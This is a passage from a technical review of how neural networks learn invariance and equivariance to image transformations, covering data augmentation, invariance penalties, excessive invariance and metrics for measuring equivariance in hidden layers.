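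The test is harsh in that every upright image in training belongs to one of the other nine digits, so a network that detects the pose can learn that an upright image is never the tenth digit. This could cause errors even in a network that otherwise handles rotation consistently. Infinitely wide networks of this kind also have a fixed kernel, whereas real networks can change theirs during training. Perin and Deny's experiments with ordinary networks agreed with the theory, but they do not rule out other networks learning a symmetry from incomplete data.

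### Where the invariance of ImageNet models comes from

If invariance depends on the variety in the training data, it should appear even without augmentation. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tested this on ImageNet with a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a vision Transformer. For each transformation they computed

$$\frac{b - d}{b},$$

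where $d$ is the distance between the last hidden layer's features for an image and its transformed copy, and $b$ is the distance for two randomly chosen images. If $d$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means complete invariance, and a score of 0 means that the copy is no closer to the original than a random image would be.

Training increased invariance to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, and most of the increase occurred without augmentation. Adding the standard random crops and flips slightly increased invariance to shifts and barely increased invariance to scale. Yet random crops alone raised ResNet18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, so better accuracy from augmentation does not imply a similar gain in invariance. Training made both networks less invariant to rotation than they were with random weights.

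Bouchacourt and colleagues checked which transformations made two pictures of the same class more alike, to find out which variations the photographs contain. The ranking differed between classes. Rotation ranked first for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position. Across the dataset, training was more likely to have increased invariance to the transformations that ranked highly.

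This supports the conclusion that learned invariance reflects the data, but it does not test transfer, because the images came from the same collection as the training set. Networks trained with crops and flips also responded less strongly to transformations not included in the augmentation, which suggests that invariance can spread. The effect could come from a more general mechanism, or from a weaker response to changes of every kind.

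### Cases where invariance carries over

Duan and Montúfar provide the main evidence that augmented networks can keep their invariance on unfamiliar inputs. Their two-layer networks, with several different activation functions, stayed almost as invariant on random noise as on digits. They tested 5,000 noise images, drawing each pixel independently from a normal distribution. The result is surprising because the noise also fills the corner pixels, whose weights training never adjusted.

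The measure might hide some of the loss of invariance. It divides the variation across an orbit by the mean output, so a constant offset can lower the error. If the outputs for four rotations are 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, the average error is 0.02. If every output is higher by 1, the error falls to 0.005, although rotation changes the outputs by the same amounts. A network whose outputs on noise include a large constant offset would therefore have a low error for a reason unrelated to symmetry.

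Duan and Montúfar conclude that nonlinear networks may still learn invariance from augmentation if they have enough data. No experiment has yet varied the loss, the depth and the test data separately, so it is unclear which of these explains why Moskalev and colleagues got different results.

Learned invariance can also extend to new amounts of a familiar transformation. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) tests CLIP models, which match images with text, on panoramas. The left and right edges of a panorama meet, so a circular shift only changes where the picture begins. After the models were fine-tuned with shifts in multiples of 32 pixels, their scores stayed within a preset bound for seven other shifts between 110 and 710 pixels. The models had learned more than the individual shifts used in training, but they were tested only on panoramas.

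### Large vision models

A large model's tolerance of one transformation is weak evidence that it will tolerate another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that mirror flips and shifts reduce the accuracy of CLIP models only slightly, while changes of scale are the hardest even for very large versions. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a large image model, on dividing photographs into labelled regions. The experiment transformed each photograph, computed DINOv2's features, reversed the transformation on the features and passed them to a simple classifier. If the features are equivariant, the result should not change. The overlap with the correct regions stayed at 0.76 after a circular shift but fell to 0.46 after a quarter-turn.

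In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two images and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. They varied how familiar and detailed the images were. The table shows how often two models recognised a true match. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Images | Rotations | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
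| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed letters in Times New Roman | 10° to 90° | 53.4% | 78.6% |

Both models did better on photographs than on sketches, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to a reliance on recognising the object instead of comparing shapes. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 recognised fewer matches among common printed letters than among handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. But it also answered "yes" more readily to the handwritten characters, wrongly accepting about 19% of the pairs that didn't match, compared with 5% for the printed letters. Its overall accuracy on the two sets was therefore nearly equal.

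This task also differs from output invariance, because a model could give a turned character the right label and still answer the question about rotation wrongly. Some smaller models almost always answered "no", even for photographs, so their failures are weak evidence of how they represent rotated images. A more direct measurement was the similarity between the features of upright and rotated characters in four image encoders, the parts of such models that process pictures. In all four, the similarity fell as the angle increased.

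### What a transfer test shows about the inside

Many augmented networks lose their invariance on unfamiliar inputs, but the results do not support the claim that all of them do. It is less clear what this loss implies about a network's internal computation. The table lists four hypothetical networks, all with invariant outputs on digits.

| Network trained on digits | Internally invariant on digits? | Invariant output on clothing? |
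|---|---|---|
| Weight-tied detectors | yes | yes |
| Learned pose correction | yes, after the correction | not always |
| Separate, unmatched detectors for each orientation | no | not always |
| Unmatched detectors that respond to all clothing in the same way | no | yes |

Either kind of network can pass or fail the test. A failure rules out the exact symmetry of a weight-tied network, which would always pass, but it does not distinguish a pose correction that goes wrong on shirts from separate detectors for each orientation. A success is even weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the inputs on which the network's asymmetry affects the output.

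A transfer test has the problem of changing both the orientation and the kind of image at once. One could instead keep the images familiar and change the task, for example by freezing the features of a network trained on rotated digits and training a new classifier on upright digits only to separate thick strokes from thin ones. If the features are the same for all four orientations of a digit, the new classifier must work equally well on all four. If the network has separate features for sideways digits, the new classifier has never learned how stroke thickness affects them, and its accuracy on those digits should fall. Accuracy could also fall if turning the digit only moves the activations to different units, so after a failure one would still need to examine the hidden layers.

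## Invariance through loss of sensitivity

A network can score well on output invariance because it responds weakly to everything. The untrained networks of Kvinge and colleagues may be an example: their class probabilities were more invariant than those of trained networks, although their features were less so. On digits and several sets of unfamiliar images, the untrained networks also had more invariant probabilities than weight-tied networks, whose symmetry is slightly inexact for the 45-degree rotations in the test. On the same images, the untrained networks had the least invariant features of the three types.

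The score for probabilities is a KL divergence, which shrinks when a network's responses shrink. The score for features divides the change under rotation by the average distance between the features of different images, so if all features become a hundred times smaller, the score stays the same. Rotating an image can therefore barely change an untrained network's features, yet change them about as much as replacing the image with a different one would.

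The effect is large for the KL divergence. A rotation that changes the label adds about 15 nats if the highest of nine logits is 15 and the others are 0. It adds only about 0.001 nats if the highest is 0.1 instead, as it might be before training.

Kvinge and colleagues only suspect that insensitivity is the cause, but there is a known mechanism for it. According to *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023), ReLU networks with standard random weights come closer to a constant function as they get deeper. In a very wide, fully connected network without bias terms, two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 43 after five and 29 after ten. After enough layers, the output hardly depends on a digit's orientation or on which digit it is. In convolutional networks, the strength of the effect depends on the images, so it may explain only part of the result. *Network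 Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023) reports that networks with this problem also tend to perform worse after training.

### A penalty on differences between copies

The augmented loss never compares two copies of an image directly, so an obvious remedy is to add a term that does. Invariance regularization minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f) + \nu\, I(f),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss on augmented data, $I$ is an invariance error and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moskalev and colleagues used the logit error for $I$ and trained the same perceptrons as before.

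| Transformations | Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Augmented | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotations | Augmented, with penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Augmented | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Augmented, with penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Moskalev and colleagues tuned $\nu$ until the networks reached a saliency similarity of 0.95, so the finding is the resulting increase in error rate. The rate doubled for rotations, from 6.0% to 12.1%, and nearly doubled for shifts.

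Smaller logits alone could explain the fall in the logit error. Dividing all logits by 70 would reduce an error of 98.6 to 0.02 without changing any labels. But it would not change the saliency similarity, which ignores the overall size of the maps. The penalty must therefore also have changed which pixels influence the output.

When the test images moved from digits towards clothing, the penalized networks stayed almost invariant, like the weight-tied ones. A constant network would also be invariant, so accuracy is more informative. The penalized networks kept a larger share of their accuracy than the augmented networks did with shifts, but not with rotations.

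### Does the penalty weaken every response?

Moskalev and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to "spectral decay", in which the penalty makes a network invariant to one set of transformations by making it less sensitive to every change in the input. They support this with a proof for a linear network $f(x) = Wx$, one image $x$ and one transformation $g$. Let $d = x - gx$ be the difference between the image and its transformed copy.

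1. The logit error is $\frac{1}{2}\|Wd\|^2$, and its gradient is $W d d^{\mathsf T}$.
2. With very small training steps, the weights follow $\frac{dW}{dt} = -W d d^{\mathsf T}$.
3. The solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{-t\, d d^{\mathsf T}}$.
4. The exponential factor cannot lengthen any vector, so the largest singular value of $W$ (the most that $W$ can stretch an input) never grows.

The conclusion is correct, but much weaker than the explanation requires. Writing out the limit shows what the penalty removes:

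$$W(\infty) = W(0)\left(I - \frac{d d^{\mathsf T}}{\|d\|^2}\right)$$

The penalty removes the model's response along $d$ and leaves its response in every perpendicular direction unchanged. In the four-input model, with $x = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and its swapped copy $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, the penalty turns the weights (3, 1, 2, −1) into (2, 2, 2, −1). Raising inputs 1 and 2 together by one adds 4 to the output both before and after this change. The penalty can also leave the largest singular value unchanged. If a model has two outputs with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4), its singular values are 1.41 and 5. The penalty sets the first to zero and leaves the second at 5.

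With many images the penalty removes more directions, but only those that the symmetry rules out anyway. Quarter-turns group the 1,296 pixels of a padded digit into 324 sets of four. An invariant linear model must weight the four pixels in a set equally, so it can respond to at most 324 independent patterns and must be insensitive to the other 972. A linear model with tied weights has the same limit. Duan and Montúfar write the condition as $WG = 0$, where $G$ is the identity minus the matrix of a quarter-turn, which means that $Wd = 0$ for every possible image. Their penalized solution approaches the hard-wired one as the penalty grows, so even a very strong penalty fits the data no worse than building the symmetry in, at least for linear networks with squared error.

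The proof also leaves out the task loss, which can strengthen the responses that the penalty does not touch.

With a second layer, the penalty can also reduce the network's sensitivity to all inputs. Let $f(x) = a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, and let the transformation swap the two inputs. For the image (1, 0), the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}a^2(w_1 - w_2)^2$. It vanishes if $w_1 = w_2$, but also if $a = 0$, which makes the output constant. Gradient descent on the penalty reduces both $a$ and the gap between the weights, while keeping $a^2 - \frac{1}{2}(w_1 - w_2)^2$ constant. Starting from $a = 1$ and weights (3, 1), this quantity is −1, so the gap cannot close and $a$ falls to zero. Starting from $a = 2$ and the same weights, the quantity is 2, and the network ends with $a \approx 1.41$ and weights (2, 2). It is then invariant and still useful, but raising both inputs by one now adds 5.7 to the output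 instead of 8. A task loss would resist the collapse, but in a network with several layers the penalty can still weaken responses unrelated to the symmetry, as Moskalev and colleagues suspect.

Their evidence for real networks is the measured largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the pixels. This value is the largest change in output per unit of a very small change in the image. They tried three penalties: the KL divergence, the logit error, and the logit error divided by the squared size of the logits. All three lowered the value well below that of the augmented networks, for both rotations and shifts, but also reduced accuracy.

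This is consistent with spectral decay but doesn't establish it. The measurement covers only the steepest direction, which may be one that the penalty was supposed to flatten. It also scales with the logits, so dividing the logits by 70 would reduce the measurement by the same factor. The third penalty is the most informative case, because shrinking the logits doesn't lower that penalty. A better test would compare the network's response to a rotation with its response to a change that alters the label, such as closing the loops of a 3 to make an 8. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a related check for a penalty used with language models, in which average sensitivity rose for most kinds of change.

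### Penalizing only the asymmetric part

Moskalev and colleagues compare the effect to training with heavy weight decay. Berndt and Stühmer (2026) derive the exact relation in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*. They split each layer's weights into the average over the group, which is equivariant, and the remainder, which is not. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole. For the swap, the weights (3, 1, 2, −1) split into (2, 2, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1, 1.5, −1.5), with squared sizes 8.5 and 6.5 and a total of 15. Ordinary weight decay penalizes both parts equally, whereas penalizing only the second pushes the layer towards symmetry without shrinking the symmetric part.

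This penalty acts on the weights instead of on sampled images, so it also corrects inputs 3 and 4, which the single training image never used. In the two-layer example, it would make $w_1$ and $w_2$ equal and leave $a$ unchanged. However, someone must decide beforehand how the activations of every hidden layer should transform. Berndt and Stühmer found that the penalty performed competitively with other methods for approximate equivariance and ran much faster than penalties that sample transformations.

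*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) applies a similar idea to unwanted cues in images. It adds strong noise along the directions that carry these cues and very little along the others, and penalizes changes in the output. This pushes the network to become insensitive mainly to the unwanted cues.

### Penalties that cost no accuracy

Several studies of convolutional networks found no loss of accuracy, or even a gain. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, penalized differences between hidden activations in a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Their penalty divides the average squared distance between augmented copies of the same image by the average squared distance between all images in the batch. If all activations shrink by half, both averages fall to a quarter and the penalty does not change, so the network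 cannot lower it by becoming uniformly less sensitive. The features became more invariant in every layer but the last. Accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% for augmentation alone, and training took about 10% longer. The researchers call the two accuracies similar, and the small difference may be due to chance.

*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) added a penalty on the KL divergence between a network's predictions for different copies of an image, mostly random crops and mirror flips. With a penalty weight of 1, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.9% on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes). On ImageNet, it rose from 79.3% to 80.1% for one network and from 81.3% to 81.9% for another, though each network was trained only once. The penalty also helped when the training loss averaged logits across copies, which allows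 predictions for single copies to be wrong as long as the average is right. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with this averaging reached 64.3% without the penalty and 75.9% with it. Very large penalty weights lowered accuracy.

The method of Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, compares the losses $\ell$ of two copies instead of their outputs:

$$\left(\sqrt{\ell(x)} - \sqrt{\ell(gx)}\right)^2$$

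In one experiment with rotated digits, the penalty raised test accuracy from 71.1% to 84.1% when augmentation covered only some angles and the test used others. When augmentation covered every angle, the penalty made almost no difference (96.0% against 95.8%). Validation accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty weight | Augmentation with every angle | Augmentation with some angles |
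|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 84.7% |
| 100 | 72.8% | 71.0% |

Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) note in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, a longer paper on the same method, that a network with all weights set to zero is perfectly invariant. On rotated digits, networks trained with some alternative penalties ended at 10% accuracy when the penalty's weight was large, which is what a constant answer would score on ten digits. The square roots in the method's penalty may help avoid this early in training. If two copies have losses of 4 and 1, the plain difference is 3 but the penalty is only 1, so the network can first learn the task. If the losses are 0.04 and 0, the plain difference and the penalty are both 0.04.

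Too much invariance also reduced accuracy on photographs. Huang, Halbe and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about photographs and then removed an irrelevant object from each one. A moderate penalty slightly improved both accuracy and consistency. A stronger penalty raised consistency to 98% but lowered accuracy by six or seven percentage points.

These losses are avoidable in theory. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) argues that even an unlimited penalty is reasonable if augmentation never changes the label and the model class contains the correct function. In practice, a strong penalty can make optimization harder. For a logistic model, Huang, Halbe and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient that remains after a given number of steps, and this bound grows with the penalty weight. A heavily penalized network may therefore simply be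 undertrained.

Several things could explain why Moskalev and colleagues found a loss in accuracy where others did not. They tuned the penalty for a very strict saliency target, while the others chose a strength that worked well for accuracy. Crops and flips also change an image less than a quarter-turn does. Finally, the perceptron Moskalev and colleagues used may have been too narrow. An ordinary layer needs 512 units to copy a weight-tied layer with 128 filters in four orientations each, and theirs had 128. Repeating the experiment with wider layers and a range of penalty weights would show how much of the six-point loss comes from invariance itself.

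### Ignoring changes that matter

Ordinary training without any penalty can also make a network too insensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when a change to the image alters the correct label. They built an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values and can be run backwards. The first numbers in the list are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

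The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. This worked for digits and for ImageNet photographs, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. Any network that reduces a photograph to 1,000 numbers must give some different images the same output, but it is surprising that these images showed recognisable objects of other classes. The invertible network was about as accurate as a standard one (29.5% error, against 28.7% for VGG19), and a gradient-based search found similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet.

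Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the loss of sensitivity to cross-entropy, because it does not train a network to use further evidence once some feature predicts the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that revealed the class. An ordinary ResNet classified every training digit correctly but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% of them, and 34.7% when it was also trained to keep class information out of the numbers that the classifier does not use.

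A network can be invariant to rotation without having learned anything about shape. If each class of digit had its own average brightness, a network could classify digits by measuring only that. It would give identical logits for a 7 rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and its internal representations would also be invariant from the first layer that computes the average onward.

Training a network to ignore small changes can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes are more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that alter the label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports small changes that led people to assign an image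 to a different class, although the models provably gave the same answer. A penalty that lowers sensitivity in general could carry the same risk. Moskalev and colleagues do not report testing for this.

Exact invariance can also make a network more sensitive. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey, where grey is 0 and the dots are 1 and −1. An ordinary linear classifier can compare the dots directly, and the smallest change that brings an image to the boundary between the classes is erasing the dot, which has size 1. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of all pixels. Darkening each of the $d$ pixels by $1/d$ brings the sum for the white dot to zero, and this change has size only $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/28 for a 28-by-28 image. The paper's notion of invariance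 is, by its own account, quite different from that of Jacobsen and colleagues.

Trained networks showed the same pattern. Singla and colleagues varied the padding of a convolutional network on MNIST, which raised the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift from 18% to 98%. The more invariant versions were easier to fool with small changes. But the effect depends on the data. In an artificial dataset of random, mutually perpendicular signals, fooling a shift-invariant network took an average change of 0.033, compared with 0.113 for a fully connected one. In a dataset of sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network was harder to fool, requiring 0.272 compared with 0.129. Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted copies add no new directions to the data.

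## Measuring invariance in hidden layers

An invariant prediction stays the same when the image is rotated, so one can test for invariance by comparing the outputs for rotated copies of the image. But nobody specifies how the features in hidden layers should change. They may stay the same, rotate with the image, move to other units, or follow a rule nobody has anticipated. A measure must therefore assume a rule, fit one to the data, or compare features in a way that doesn't need one.

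Sometimes no rule can predict a layer's features for a transformed input from its features for the original. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the condition for such a rule to exist: if two inputs have the same features, their transformed copies must too. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, the transformation swaps them, and the layer keeps only the first. The inputs (3, 1) and (3, 5) both have the feature 3, but their swapped copies have the features 1 and 5. No rule applied to the feature 3 can give both. The layer may still be perfect for its task if the correct answer depends only on the first number. A rule can exist even when a layer discards information. For example, if the layer keeps only the sum of the two numbers, swapping them leaves the feature unchanged.

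### Assuming that features stay the same or turn like the image

The simplest assumption is that features don't change at all when an image is rotated. Quiroga and colleagues test this one unit at a time by dividing the unit's transformation variance by its sample variance. The transformation variance is how much the unit's activation varies as one image is rotated, averaged over images. The sample variance is how much it varies between images in the same orientation, averaged over orientations. For example, if a unit outputs 1, 3, 1, 3 for the four rotations of one digit and 5, 7, 5, 7 for another, the two variances are 1.33 and 8, and the score is 0.17. A score of 0 means the unit is invariant, and a score of 1 means that rotating an image changes the activation about as much as replacing it with another image does.

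Dividing by the sample variance removes the effect of a unit's scale but causes problems for units that hardly respond. If a unit is dead, meaning it outputs the same value for every input, both variances are zero, and Quiroga and colleagues give it a score of 1 as a compromise. A unit connected to the black border of a picture may respond only when a shift moves something into the border. Its sample variance can then be close to zero while its transformation variance is not, which makes the score very large.

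Scoring units separately also misses equivariance. The first unit in the weight-tied four-pixel layer and the first unit in the untied version both output 3, 1, 0 and 0 as a single bright pixel moves around the image. Neither unit is invariant, and both get the same score, even though only the tied layer's units are exact rotated copies of one another.

The empirical equivariance deviation of Kvinge and colleagues allows other rules. For a set of images $D$ and a group $G$, it is

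$$\frac{1}{|D|\,|G|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{g \in G} m\big(f(gx),\; g\hat f(x)\big),$$

where $m$ is a distance and the $g$ in front of $\hat f(x)$ stands for the assumed rule. The reference $\hat f(x)$ is the mean of $f$ over all transformations that should leave the features unchanged under that rule. If the rule is "no change", this is the mean over the whole orbit. If the features should turn with the image, it is simply $f(x)$.

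For the last hidden layer, Kvinge and colleagues assume no change and divide the result by the average distance between the features of different images, so the score does not depend on the scale of the features.

The division creates a new ambiguity, though. If turning an image moves its features by 1 and different images are 4 apart, the score is 0.25. If turning moves them by 2 and different images are 16 apart, the score is 0.125, even though the orbits are more spread out. This may explain a result that surprised Kvinge and colleagues. With cosine similarity as the distance, ordinary networks trained on rotated digits seemed more invariant than weight-tied ones, but the order reversed without the division. They suspect the ordinary networks are better at spreading different images apart.

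For convolutional layers, Kvinge and colleagues assume that each channel (the feature map one filter produces) rotates exactly as the image does. In weight-tied networks, rotating the image also moves responses from one channel to another, so they match the channels according to the architecture before comparing them. In an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct match. If such a network had learned four rotated copies of a filter, the score would be based on the wrong channels and would indicate a lack of equivariance.

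### Very small rotations

For rotations by any angle, one can measure how quickly symmetry breaks down as the rotation begins. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, turn an image by a small angle $t$, compute its features, turn the features back by $t$, and take the rate of change at $t = 0$. With $r_t$ for the rotation, this is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\; r_t^{-1} f(r_t x).$$

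Their local equivariance error is the squared length of this vector, averaged over images and divided by the number of features. If the derivative is zero for every possible input, $f$ is exactly equivariant to rotation by any angle. Turning the hidden features back requires assuming how they rotate. Arrays with a spatial layout are rotated like images, and class scores are left unchanged.

This error can be traced to individual layers. If layer $h$ comes before the rest of the network, $f$, then

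$$\mathcal{L}(f \circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + J_f\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where the matrix $J_f$ contains the slopes of $f$ at $h(x)$. Each layer contributes its own error, multiplied by whatever the later layers do to it. The contributions are vectors and can partly cancel, so their lengths need not add up to the length of the total.

The Lie derivative also captures effects smaller than a pixel. Suppose an image contains a wave with seven cycles but has only eight pixels in a row. The pixel values look like a wave with a single cycle, and shifting the original wave slightly to the right makes the visible wave move left. This distortion is called aliasing. Tests that shift images by whole pixels can't detect it, which matters because ReLUs and similar functions create fine patterns of this kind inside a network. Gruver and colleagues also compared their measure with two others that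 use shifts of up to 10 pixels, and found similar trends across hundreds of pretrained models.

However, a derivative at zero degrees does not measure the effect of a 90-degree rotation. A network with filters tied across four orientations is exactly symmetric under 90-degree rotations but not under a one-degree rotation, so its Lie derivative is generally not zero.

*LieGG* reverses the problem. Instead of choosing a transformation and measuring its effect, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, assume that the output does not change and search for the transformations of the input that achieve this. A small transformation with matrix $h$ changes the input $x$ by $hx$ and the output $F$ by approximately

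$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, h_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Setting this to zero for every training example gives linear equations for the entries of $h$. The solutions are the symmetries the network has learned.

Take $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Up to a factor of 2, each example gives the equation

$$h_{11}x_1^2 + (h_{12} + h_{21})\,x_1x_2 + h_{22}x_2^2 = 0.$$

With enough examples, the only solutions have $h_{11} = h_{22} = 0$ and $h_{12} = -h_{21}$, which is a rotation. If the network had learned $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ instead, the condition would be $h_{12} = -4h_{21}$, which moves points around an ellipse. The output would then be exactly invariant, but to the wrong transformation. LieGG therefore has two scores. The symmetry variance measures how much the output changes under the best transformation LieGG finds, which is zero in the ellipse example. The symmetry bias measures how far that transformation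 is from the true one, so it is nonzero here.

Both scores were zero for an untrained network with a built-in symmetry, as they should be. For photographs or digits, a full search would have too many unknowns, so the *LieGG* paper considers only transformations that a 2-by-2 matrix can apply to pixel positions. These include rotation, scaling and shearing, but not shifts. The method also works only for transformations that can be built up from tiny steps, so it cannot find a symmetry that holds only for mirror flips or quarter-turns. A constant network satisfies all the equations, so a low symmetry variance can again mean that the network is insensitive to its input.

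### Fitting a rule to the data

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimate the rule instead of assuming it. They look for one matrix $A$ and one offset $b$ such that

$$f(gx) \approx A f(x) + b$$

for every image. For the earlier feature $z = x + 1$, which becomes $2 - z$ when the sign of $x$ flips, the fit would find $A = -1$ and $b = 2$.

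The fit needs many coefficients. Lenc and Vedaldi began with a hand-designed set of features that records edge directions in small cells of an image. Predicting a 5-by-5 block of cells took a million coefficients, and they had only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. The fit worked best when each predicted number could depend on only five of the original ones. They checked this with a half-turn of the image, which only reorders the features. The sparse fit recovered the reordering exactly, while the unrestricted fits did not, although they could have represented it.

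They then tested the fitted rules on AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, by measuring how the rules affected its predictions. They transformed an image, computed its features up to a certain layer, used the rule to undo the transformation in those features, and passed the result to the rest of the network. The table shows how often the network's top prediction was wrong. On untransformed images, its error rate was 43%.

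| Layer with the correction | Upside-down flip | Quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 44% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 46% | 47% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 51% | 53% |

A linear rule thus repairs almost all the damage in the first layer and much of it in the fifth. For left-right mirror flips, the error rate was 44% without correction, so none was needed.

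Passing the features on to the rest of the network matters because the rule that reproduces the features most accurately may not give the most accurate predictions. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted some rules to reproduce the features and others to reduce classification errors. From the third layer onwards, the rules fitted to classification gave much better predictions but reproduced the features less accurately. A rule fitted to classification might restore the correct label without restoring the original features. Its success shows that the layer still contains the information the classifier needs, but is weaker evidence that the features themselves follow the rule.

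Relying on geometry alone is risky too. Sun studied how features change when an object changes colour. A random rotation of the feature space could match the true change better than a correctly fitted rule on one geometric score, yet it completely destroyed the network's later behaviour.

Linear fits also fail when the true rule is not linear. Suppose a layer stores $a$, $b$ and $(a+b)^2$, and a quarter-turn changes $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The squared feature becomes $(a-b)^2$. The layer is equivariant because one can calculate this new value from $a$ and $b$, but no weighted sum of the three stored numbers equals $(a-b)^2$. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, built an exactly equivariant set of features with squares of this kind. Fitted linear rules left errors of about 0.7, which one could easily mistake for a lack of equivariance.

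### Correlated positions

In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) compare a layer's activations for original and transformed images without naming a rule for each transformation. They arrange the activations for the original images in a table with one row for each position in the feature map and one column for each combination of image and channel, and make a second table for the transformed images. They then use canonical correlation analysis, a standard method, to find weighted sums of positions in one table that vary together with weighted sums of positions in the other.

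The equivariance score is the average correlation between these matched sums. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by the similarity of the two sets of weights before averaging. If turning the image moves a pattern from the top of the feature map to the right side, a sum over positions at the top matches a sum over positions on the right. The correlation is high but the weights differ, so the layer scores high on equivariance and low on invariance.

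Lin and colleagues tested the scores by transforming activations from a convolutional layer directly. Without any transformation, both scores were close to 1. Under shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. Unrelated activations scored near zero on both.

This validation only moved activations between positions, so it could not expose a problem with channels. SEIS compares each channel with the same channel of the transformed image, but in a weight-tied layer, a quarter-turn moves a response from one channel to the next, so the channels no longer match. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied the true transformation rule of a weight-tied network, SEIS scored the information as destroyed, although none was lost. SEIS also requires a spatial layout, so it cannot measure features after the network has averaged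 over positions, as many networks do just before the classifier.

### Shared information

Schlesinger and colleagues start from a weaker requirement. If a layer is equivariant, the features of an image determine the features of its turned copy, and the other way round, because the rule can be reversed. Mutual information measures how far this is true. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the average number of bits needed to identify the value of $Y$, and the mutual information $I(Y; Y')$ is the number of those bits that one saves by already knowing $Y'$. The normalized version is

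$$\mathrm{NMI}(Y, Y') = \frac{2\,I(Y; Y')}{H(Y) + H(Y')}.$$

The measure equals 1 exactly when $Y$ and $Y'$ determine each other. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the features of the original and rotated images, any value below 1 rules out equivariance.

For example, Schlesinger and colleagues applied two image filters to all 65,536 possible 4-by-4 images with two pixel values. The Sobel-X filter measures how much brighter an image is on the right of a pixel than on the left. The Laplacian compares a pixel with its four neighbours, so the filter looks the same after a quarter-turn. The researchers reduced each output to two levels and added up the results in each quadrant.

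| Rotation | NMI for Sobel-X | NMI for the Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

Sobel-X fails at 90 degrees because it does not measure differences between top and bottom. Away from the borders, it gives zero for both a blank image and one with horizontal stripes. After a quarter-turn, the blank image still gives zero, but the stripes are vertical and produce a response. Sun's condition applies here, since two images with the same features have turned copies with different features. The original and turned images share only 1.27 of the 6.49 bits in the filter's output, a ratio of 0.195.

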